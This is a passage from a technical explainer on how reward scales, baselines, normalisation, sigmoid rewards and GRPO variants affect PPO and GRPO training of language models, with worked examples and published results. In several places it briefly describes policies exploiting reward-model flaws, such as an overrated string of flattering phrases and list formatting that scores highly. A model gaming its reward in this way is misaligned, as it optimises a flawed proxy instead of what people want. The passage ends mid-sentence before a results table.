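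$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Adding a constant $c$ to every score for the prompt multiplies both $Z$ and every term by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the constant cancels. Doubling the scores, however, has exactly the same effect as halving $\beta$, because $2r/\beta = r/(\beta/2)$.

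Suppose the reference policy writes the four wedding notes equally often:

| Note | Score | Ideal share, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 44.7% | 59.7% | 99.995% |
| B | 1.5 | 27.1% | 22.0% | 0.005% |
| C | 1.4 | 24.5% | 18.0% | 0.0006% |
| D | −0.5 | 3.7% | 0.4% | almost 0 |

Doubling the scores at β = 1 would give the β = 0.5 column. At β = 0.05, A's lead of 0.5 over B multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training stops long before this ideal, but the ideal shows the direction of training.

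A published value of β therefore says little about the strength of the penalty unless the scale of the rewards is also known. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used 0.05 to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation project, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 0.005 for general chatbot prompts.

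OpenAI's first language-model project, in 2019, adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This adjustment would partly compensate for rewards on the wrong scale. *VinePPO* (2024) notes that more recent implementations typically omit it. With a fixed β, the developer has to set the reward scale correctly.

### Why the constant still matters during training

In the earlier example with only notes A and B, sampling A gave a gradient estimate of 1.0 and sampling B gave −0.75, for an average of 0.125. If the reward model adds 10 to both scores, the estimates become 6.0 and −5.75. The average is still 0.125, but each estimate is nearly 50 times as large as the quantity it estimates.

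A baseline of 11.75 would remove this noise, and in PPO the critic has to supply it. Until the critic has learned the extra 10, every response to the prompt gets a positive advantage, including note D, which never declines the invitation. Clipping makes this slightly worse because its direction depends on the sign of the advantage, so the effects of the constant no longer cancel exactly after the first step on a batch.

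Huang and colleagues found such offsets when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model from four random seeds. The model's average score on the validation data varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4, while the scores that a single model gave to different summaries had a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a formal objection to PPO. Two reward functions express identical preferences if they differ only by an amount $\delta(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ and not on the response $y$. In the simplest case, the advantage is $r(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V$ is the critic's prediction, so the two reward functions give equal advantages only if the critics' predictions also differ by $\delta(x)$. But two training runs that start from the same critic start with the same predictions, so they make different updates from the same responses.

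Their alternative, Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), avoids the critic by using the pairwise form of the policy gradient from the previous section. A second response $y'$ to the same prompt takes the place of the critic's baseline, so any constant drops out of the score difference. To take several steps on the same responses, P3O also multiplies by a probability ratio for each one:

$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y')}\right].$$

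Wu and colleagues tried clipping the two responses separately and jointly, and joint clipping gave steadier results. In their 2023 experiments on models with up to six billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. P3O also reached higher rewards for the same KL divergence. But P3O also treats the whole response as one action and has no critic, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from ignoring the constant.

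Most of the objection no longer applies once the critic is well trained. When the critic predicts the expected reward for each prompt, its predictions include $\delta(x)$, so the advantages are the same under both reward functions. The theorem applies to critics with the same starting point, so the problem is worst early in training and on unfamiliar prompts.

Many developers start the critic from a copy of the reward model, which has already learned the offsets. This only partly solves the problem, because the reward model learned to score finished text, while the critic has to make predictions partway through. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a reward model gave a finished summary 0.65, but its outputs at the earlier tokens shown were almost all negative, and as low as −7.04. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that starting the critic from the reward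 model or from the starting policy gave similar final results, and that training the critic on its own before updating the policy made PPO more stable.

### Subtracting a baseline score

Developers can also remove offsets before the scores reach the critic, most simply by subtracting the same number from every score. In its summarisation project, OpenAI shifted its reward model's output so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same.

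Subtracting the overall mean fixes the overall level of the scores but not the differences between prompts. In the earlier example, the wedding notes scored 12.0, 11.5, 11.4 and 9.5, and two explanations of compound interest scored 3.0 and 2.2. Subtracting the overall mean of about 8.3 leaves every note above zero and both explanations below it. Subtracting the score of one reference answer per prompt works better. With note B and the weaker explanation as references, the notes score 0.5, 0, −0.1 and −2.0, and the explanations score 0.8 and 0.

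The zero point also matters for fixed penalties. Huang and colleagues give a reward of −1 to any summary that doesn't end properly, because the reward model learned to score only complete ones. In one of their examples, the reference summary scores −1.66 and the starting model's summary scores −3.42. An unfinished summary of that post would get a higher reward than either, even though reference summaries average 0 across the dataset.

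Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract the average score of $k$ responses that the starting model wrote to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{contrastive}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{base}}).$$

They generate and score these responses before reinforcement learning begins, so the method adds little work during training. They tested it on Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and people decided the cases where it gave a tie or its verdicts conflicted. On prompts that test harmlessness, the contrastive version beat ordinary PPO in 32.4% of comparisons, lost in 14.7%, and tied in the rest. On helpfulness, the paper reports the contrastive version's lead as 23.0 points in one place and 18.5 in another. Each test used about 100 prompts, so the figures are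 rough.

On helpfulness, the lead over PPO grew from 2.9 points with one baseline response to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. A single baseline response can be unusually good or bad, and subtracting its score adds that error to every reward for the prompt.

In theory, subtraction can't change the ideal policy, because it only adds a constant per prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that subtraction alone made no difference in practice either. Shen and colleagues' gains could come from less noise during training, but they changed the scale as well. They multiplied the contrastive reward by

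$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of the original reward}}{\text{running mean of the contrastive reward}}.$$

If the mean score is 2.0 before the subtraction and 0.4 after it, λ is 5 and the rescaling makes every score gap five times as large, which is the same as dividing β by five. If every raw score were 10 higher, λ would be 30. The rescaling therefore brings back some of the dependence on an arbitrary zero point that the subtraction removed.

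Another option is to subtract a running mean of each prompt's rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this for image generators and also divided by each prompt's running standard deviation. A running mean needs no reference answers, but it works only if the same prompts come up often enough to give a good estimate.

### Dividing by the spread and clipping

After subtracting a mean $\mu$, developers often divide by a standard deviation $s$ to put different reward models on a similar scale, and may also clip extreme values:

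$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \mu}{s},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations calculate a mean and standard deviation on a calibration dataset before training, then subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Others update both numbers during training. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this operation whitening, and uses "normalisation" for scaling rewards to between 0 and 1. Many papers use the two words interchangeably.

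The most important choice is whether to divide before or after adding the KL penalty. Dividing only the reward model's score by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying β by $s$, while dividing the combined reward shrinks the score and the penalty equally and so preserves their balance.

Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation can change that balance during training. Shen and colleagues found that the standard deviation kept rising, so the rewards gradually shrank and learning slowed. Removing the division improved their results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also reports no benefit from dividing by a running standard deviation without clipping, since PPO training went much the same with or without the division.

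PPO can also whiten the per-token rewards, which include the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues describe a version that subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds the mean back. Without that last step, whitening would shift every token's reward by the same amount, and so reward or punish responses for their length. They found that whitening led to shorter summaries even with the mean restored.

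Whitening the advantages is more common. The PPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which uses no critic, does the same over the whole batch and argues that the mean and standard deviation become nearly constant with 1,024 or more samples. Because the advantages already include the KL penalty, whitening them controls the size of the update without changing the effective β. It doesn't correct a bad critic, though, because subtracting a single batch mean can't remove errors that differ between prompts.

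Clipping discards information about the gaps between scores. The wedding notes have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.95, so their standardised scores are 0.95, 0.42, 0.32 and −1.68. Clipping at $\delta = 0.3$ turns these into 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, so A and C now get the same reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested this limit and found that training was stable for a while, but the KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising. Looser limits produced higher rewards later on, but human judges didn't find the responses better. The paper recommends a loose limit with a KL penalty.

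Several published PPO recipes combine these steps:

| Recipe | Reward scores | Advantages | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | reference summaries average 0, whitening optional | whitened | starts from the reward model |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | running mean and standard deviation, then clipped | no separate step recommended | starts from the reward model, trains alone first |
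| *OpenRLHF* (2024), a training library | normalised | normalised across all machines | starts from the reward model, policy frozen at first |
| Fu and colleagues | sigmoid of the difference from reference answers | normalised within the batch | starts from the reward model |

Library defaults change between versions, so two runs that both use "PPO" may scale rewards differently.

### Centring the reward model itself

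Developers can instead discourage offsets while training the reward model, by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(w) + r(l)\big)^2.$$

The first part depends only on the gap between the winner's and loser's scores, so the second part can move their average to zero without changing that gap. A pair with scores of 12.0 and 11.5 would move to 0.25 and −0.25. If a response appears in several pairs, the averages can't all be zero, and the second part also pulls the scores slightly closer together. A small η keeps this effect minor.

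The term comes from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which combined several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores. Those values are meaningful only if the models share a zero point. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the term for a similar reason. It measures uncertainty by how much several scoring heads disagree, and different offsets would be counted as disagreement.

The resulting zero point is still a convention. *PerSPL* (2026) found that centring alone had little effect on how often a reward model ranked pairs correctly. It helped when the model also learned from unpaired responses, where the zero point matters.

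### Rewards that level off

Subtracting a mean or dividing by a constant doesn't bound the reward, so a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model can still get a very high score. Passing the score through a function that flattens out at high values limits this.

Wang and colleagues derive one such curve by defining a good response as one that would beat a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response is good with probability $p(y) = \sigma(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}})$. They want the trained policy to multiply each response's original probability by $p(y)^{1/\beta}$. KL-penalised training multiplies it by $e^{u(y)/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward, and the two match if

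$$u(y) = \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

If two responses would beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the odds of producing the better one rather than the other by about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is only 1.01. Well below the reference score, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so improving a bad response still raises the reward almost as much as it raises the raw score.

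The reference score sets where the curve starts to flatten. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward, because a score of zero has no fixed meaning. With a suitable reference, the log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence they tested. The policy also relied less on tricks that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional.

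The log-sigmoid also makes it easier to combine separate rewards. Suppose one response would beat the reference answers 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another would beat them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding log-sigmoid rewards favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because it is more likely to be good in both respects.

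Preference As Reward, which Fu and colleagues propose, leaves out the logarithm and uses the probability of beating a reference answer as the reward:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big).$$

The $M$ reference answers come from the starting model. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so the score differences are small at first and fall where the sigmoid is steepest. The method still uses an ordinary reward model and applies a sigmoid to the score differences, rather than using a pairwise judge that reads both responses.

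Now add a note E, a string of flattering phrases that the reward model wrongly gives a score of 9.0. With B as the reference, the rewards are:

| Note | Raw score | Minus B's score | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9.0 | 7.5 | 0.999 | −0.001 |
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| C | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.48 | −0.74 |
| D | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.12 | −2.13 |

E's lead over A falls from 7.0 to 0.38 with the sigmoid and 0.47 with the log-sigmoid. E still ranks first because neither function changes the order of the scores. Saturation weakens the incentive to exploit the reward model but doesn't correct the model's mistake.

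Unlike raw scores, a sigmoid reward also limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy and still improve the objective. At the start, the policy's responses beat the reference answers half the time, so the average reward starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5. A policy that improves on the starting objective therefore can't have a KL divergence above $0.5/\beta$, which is 10 for β = 0.05.

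### Experiments with Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The win rates include an adjustment for length:

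| Reward given to PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean. The maximum reward therefore rose with the policy's scores. The min-max version, which stays between 0 and 1, did nearly as well as Preference As Reward, so fixed limits may matter more than the exact shape of the curve. During a second pass, however, the min-max version's win rate fell, while that of Preference As Reward held steady.

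These figures exaggerate the difference between a good and a bad run, because they measure the model at the end of training. Stopping the raw-score run earlier would have produced a much better model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate, and say its main benefit is to make the stopping point less critical. The KL penalty was also weak, and raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in separate raw-score runs also improved the win rate.

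The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that it has no lower limit, so very bad responses can still produce large errors for the critic. The two projects also used different models, judges and KL penalties, and Wang and colleagues tried many values of β.

Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the critic's task harder, and that its errors then make policy updates too aggressive. They prove that with their method the variance of the critic's target is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ discounts later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to be a useful explanation. A simpler and better explanation is that the sigmoid reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, and it arrives only once, at the end of the response.

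Their tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data support the explanation. On Gemma2-9B, PPO collapsed to a win rate of zero with raw scores but stayed stable with Preference As Reward. Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed with raw scores but kept a win rate above 60% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. GRPO, which has no critic, benefited less from the sigmoid. On Llama, its final win rate was about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% with raw scores, but on Qwen raw scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81%.

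### What saturation costs

The sigmoid shrinks differences between very good responses, whether those differences are real or false. For example, responses that score 4 and 6 points above the reference get rewards of 0.982 and 0.998, so a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.016. At 4 points above the reference, the curve is only about one fourteenth as steep as it is at the reference score.

Whether flattening high scores helps depends on how reliable they are. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the reward model's predicted win probability matched the judge's verdicts up to about 80%. Above that, responses no longer won as often as predicted. If a reward model stays accurate at high scores, flattening them would discard useful information.

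The sigmoid also flattens out at the bottom. On a prompt where the policy does far worse than the reference answer, a terrible response and a bad one both get rewards near zero, so PPO has little to learn from. The log-sigmoid doesn't flatten out there. Developers may also need a smaller β after changing to either curve, because the rewards cover a narrower range. Wang and colleagues had to reduce β to reach the same KL divergence.

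### Signs that the scale is wrong

If the critic's loss stays high, prompt offsets may be the cause. The earlier check on the spread of scores within and between prompts will show whether they are. For the wedding notes and interest explanations, with scores around 11 and 3, differences between the two prompts account for 97% of the variance if both prompts are weighted equally. Most of the critic's training then goes into distinguishing the prompts. Another indication is that all the responses to one prompt have advantages of the same sign. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt and training the critic before the policy both help.

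A KL divergence that keeps growing suggests that the rewards are too large for β. You can't see this in the reward curve. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with one-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and their total reward, after subtracting the penalty, was higher than in the other runs. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time, and some summaries ran words together without spaces. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points of reward, so the policy must have found text that raised the score by more than that. A sigmoid reward can rise by at most 1 point, so it could not have offset that penalty at the same β.

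*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends tracking response length and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, alongside KL divergence. In the paper's collapsed runs, responses became longer and more predictable while the reward kept rising. A developer who sees this can raise β, shrink the scores or go back to an earlier checkpoint. They should also have people or a separate judge compare some of the responses.

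A few prompts can also dominate the batch, because those with larger score gaps have more influence on the shared weights. Dividing all rewards or advantages by one standard deviation doesn't change each prompt's relative influence. Summing the absolute advantages for each prompt shows which ones have the most. If their large gaps come from obvious defects, such as cut-off answers, a sigmoid or a loose clip will reduce their influence. The extra influence may be right, though, when the gaps reflect serious errors such as dangerous medical advice.

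## What GRPO's normalisation does to reward scores

GRPO deals with the missing zero point without a critic or a reference answer, by subtracting each group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. For the four wedding notes, these are 1.1 and 0.95:

| Note | Score | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
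| D | −0.5 | −1.6 | −1.68 |

Now replace every score $r_i$ with $a r_i + c$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a \cdot \text{mean} + c$ and the standard deviation becomes $a \cdot \text{std}$, so

$$\frac{(a r_i + c) - (a \cdot \text{mean} + c)}{a \cdot \text{std}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}.$$

Scores of 12.0, 11.5, 11.4 and 9.5 therefore give the same advantages, as do scores of 20, 15, 14 and −5. Both $a$ and $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Centring the scores, subtracting a reference answer's score and dividing by a dataset-wide standard deviation are all preparations for PPO that cancel in GRPO. Doubling the scores doesn't weaken the KL penalty either, since GRPO adds the penalty after the division. Applying a sigmoid or clipping the scores still matters, because it changes their relative spacing.

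GRPO's normalisation preserves the relative spacing of the reward scores. A's lead over B is five times B's lead over C both before and after normalisation. The preference labels support that ratio only under the Bradley-Terry assumption. If A beats B 62% of the time and D 92% of the time, the gap between A and D is 5.0 times the gap between A and B under Bradley-Terry's logistic curve, but 4.6 times under Thurstone's normal curve.

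Dividing by the standard deviation also erases differences between prompts in how widely their scores spread. In every group whose scores aren't all equal, the squared advantages average exactly 1. This is useful if a prompt's scores are spread out only because labelers happened to be consistent on it. But if four pieces of medical advice, one of them dangerous, score 20, 15, 14 and −5, they get the same advantages as the wedding notes.

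### Near-ties at full strength

Suppose the policy writes four very similar notes that score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.007, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the top note would beat the bottom one only 50.5% of the time, yet its advantage is larger than A's. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the score gaps in this group about 135 times as much as it magnifies those between the wedding notes.

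Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Residual Advantage* (2026) uses $10^{-6}$, which is far too small to matter here. A constant of 0.1 would cut the top note's advantage from 1.41 to 0.09 and A's only from 0.95 to 0.86. However, the advantages would again depend on the scale of the scores.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with a simple model in which each score is the response's true value plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly the variance of the true values plus $\tau^2$. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so these errors vary only from one response to another. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.1. Errors make up about 1% of the variance in a group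 whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.95, but 80% if that standard deviation is 0.05. GRPO's normalisation gives both groups equal weight in training. ArenaRL and Pref-GRPO, which compare the responses in a group directly, are partly a response to this problem.

### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* under the name Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They were training on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains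 that with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. The slope of that curve is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$, so a small increase in $p$ counts about five times as much on the harder problem.

Subtracting the group mean doesn't bias the direction of the update, even though a baseline shouldn't depend on the response it applies to and the mean includes that response's own score. The other three wedding notes average 0.8, and using that as the baseline would give A an advantage of 1.2, which is 4/3 of the 0.9 that Dr. GRPO gives it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this factor is always $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ responses, so only the size of the update changes. Dividing by the standard deviation does bias the direction, because the standard deviation also depends on which responses the policy wrote. According to *SocialRL* (2026), this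 bias shrinks in proportion to $1/G$.

Li and colleagues tested the division with the kind of scores that matter here. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts in groups of eight, using a reward model of the Bradley-Terry type, and GPT-4o judged the two win rates:

| Measure | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
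| Arena-Hard win rate on creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The margins of error on the creative-writing figures just overlap. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a reward that also favoured varied answers, leaving out the division again raised the AlpacaEval figure, from 51.6% to 55.2%, but lowered the creative-writing figure from 69.7% to 68.8%. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. Liu and colleagues' experiments can't isolate the effect of the division, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. Its clearest benefit, shorter wrong answers, probably comes from the second change.

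*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues for keeping the division because it stops prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating, which makes the gradient less noisy and training steadier. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on four tasks with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The best success rates were within a percentage point of each other on three tasks, but on FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. The rewards came from the tasks rather than a reward model, but a gap that large is a reason to test before dropping the division.

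Such comparisons also mix two effects, because removing the division changes both the size of the updates and the balance between prompts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages shrink by nearly a factor of 3 when one response in eight is correct. With reward-model scores, the advantages shrink if the standard deviation is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. A developer who drops the division therefore has to retune β, and the overall scale of the scores then matters as much as it does in PPO.

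### Skipping groups with little spread

Another remedy keeps the division by the standard deviation but skips the groups it distorts most, those whose scores are nearly equal. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this for right-or-wrong rewards by skipping any group in which every response gets the same reward, since all the advantages in that group are zero. Fitted scores are almost never exactly equal, so the developer has to choose a minimum spread below which a group is skipped.

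Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the batch's total variance. In a batch with only the wedding notes and the four near-identical notes, the wedding notes account for more than 99.9% of the variance, so the other group is dropped. Across the four tasks, this raised GRPO's average success rate by 3.7 points and Dr. GRPO's by 0.8, although GRPO lost 3.0 points on FrozenLake. One would expect GRPO to gain more on average, since Dr. GRPO already gives low-variance groups little weight.

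Their measurements also suggest why skipping low-variance prompts helps. They sorted prompts by reward variance and measured how much of each gradient came from the rewards and how much from the KL and entropy terms, which restrain the policy regardless of the prompt. The reward part grew with the variance while the KL and entropy part stayed the same, so the KL and entropy terms make up more of the update on low-variance prompts. The reward part didn't vanish when the variance was close to zero, but it carried almost no useful information.

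Variance is a good guide to which groups to train on only if it reflects real differences between responses. When Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of FrozenLake, filtering by variance helped with up to half of the moves random, but not at 80% or above. Reward-model errors could also remove the benefit, because one badly overrated response is enough to give its group a high variance. Held-out labels can be used to check whether small score gaps are meaningful. If the higher-scoring response wins barely half of the comparisons when the gap is below 0.2, groups whose scores all lie within 0.2 of each other provide little useful training signal.

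### Group size

Larger groups give better estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but they also allow a single extreme score to have a larger advantage. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum advantage as $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, which is 2.5 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64. This assumes the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ instead makes every advantage about 7% larger at group size 8.

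An extreme score also changes the advantages of the other responses. Add note E from the previous section, the string of flattering phrases with a mistaken score of 9.0:

| Note | Score | Advantage without E | Advantage with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9.0 | – | 1.93 |
| A | 2.0 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.42 | −0.36 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.32 | −0.39 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.68 | −0.97 |

Dividing by the standard deviation limits E's advantage, but E raises the mean so much that training now makes A less likely. Training still pushes D's probability down, but less strongly than before.

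For a fixed number of responses, larger groups also mean fewer prompts. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 128 responses per step on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Without filtering, the success rate was 24.2% with 32 prompts and four responses each, and 15.6% with eight prompts and 16 responses each. With filtering, the rates were 27.4% and 23.6%. These were probably PPO runs, because another setting had only one response per prompt, which would leave GRPO without a baseline. The results suggest that a variety of prompts helps, but they don't show which group size is best for GRPO.

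### The objective GRPO optimises

If the division changes how much each prompt counts, GRPO can't be maximising the average score minus a KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out what it does maximise by asking where training would stop. They look for a stationary policy, one that GRPO's update would leave unchanged, and they ignore clipping and treat each prompt separately. Any response that such a policy still writes has the probability

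$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta},$$

where $a(y)$ is the average advantage of $y$ in groups sampled from the policy itself.

The ideal policy for PPO multiplied each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ instead. Part of the difference comes from GRPO's KL term. GRPO estimates the divergence for each sampled response as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

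This estimate has the correct average when the samples come from the current policy, but its gradient matches that of the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. That divergence grows when the policy gives little probability to responses that are common under the reference policy, so poor responses lose probability more slowly. With β = 0.04, a response with an average advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability, whereas exponential weighting would leave it almost none.

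Dividing the scores by their standard deviation σ accounts for the rest of the difference. In very large groups, this has the same effect as replacing the penalty coefficient β with βσ, which is 0.038 for the wedding notes and 0.0003 for the four near-identical notes. The penalty also weakens during training because σ falls as the policy settles on one kind of response.

When a group has only two responses, the higher-scoring one always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap between their scores. A response's average advantage is then its chance of outscoring another response from the policy minus its chance of being outscored, so GRPO maximises a win rate based on the reward model's scores.

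Vojnovic and Yun solve the case of a prompt with only two possible responses. Suppose the reference policy writes the higher-scoring one 10% of the time and β is 0.04. Their formulas, and the exponential one for PPO, give these final probabilities:

| Objective | Score gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score minus KL penalty | 12.5% | 57.5% | almost 100% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
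| GRPO, very large groups | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A score gap of 0.01 means labelers are almost evenly split, yet GRPO would end up writing the slightly favoured response nearly every time. As with PPO's ideal policy, these numbers show only the direction in which training pushes the policy. Without the division by the standard deviation, the reward part of the objective is the average score again. Correcting the KL estimate as well restores the exponential formula for the ideal policy.

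### Ranks instead of scores

Groups of two already ignore everything except the order of the scores. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), which Choi and colleagues published in February 2026, does the same for groups of any size. It is their answer to GRPO's reliance on the gaps between scores. GOPO gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly in between. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the best, then

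$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i) - 1\big)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

Everything else in GRPO stays the same. For the wedding notes, the change looks like this:

| Note | Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.32 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.68 | −2.00 |

Using ranks limits the effect of an extreme score. With E in the group, A's advantage is 1.00 instead of −0.21, although E still comes first. But ranks also exaggerate small differences between scores, as the earlier example of rank scores showed. Labelers would prefer B to C only about 52% of the time, yet ranking gives the two opposite advantages.

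Ranks don't solve the problem of near-ties either. The notes with scores of 1.01 and 0.99 get 2 and −2, further from zero than GRPO put them. The two notes at 1.00 get 0.67 and −0.67 in an arbitrary order, unless the developer averages their ranks, as Pronesti and colleagues do. Choi and colleagues say that amplifying small differences is an advantage because the differences are "small but reliable". But a well-calibrated Bradley-Terry model gives two responses close scores when it can't predict which one people would prefer, which implies that small differences are unreliable.

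The experiments used instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step took 128 prompts with eight responses each, and existing reward models supplied the scores. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering chat prompts. GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of steps, in random order. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided. Averaged over three sampling temperatures, GOPO's win rates were:

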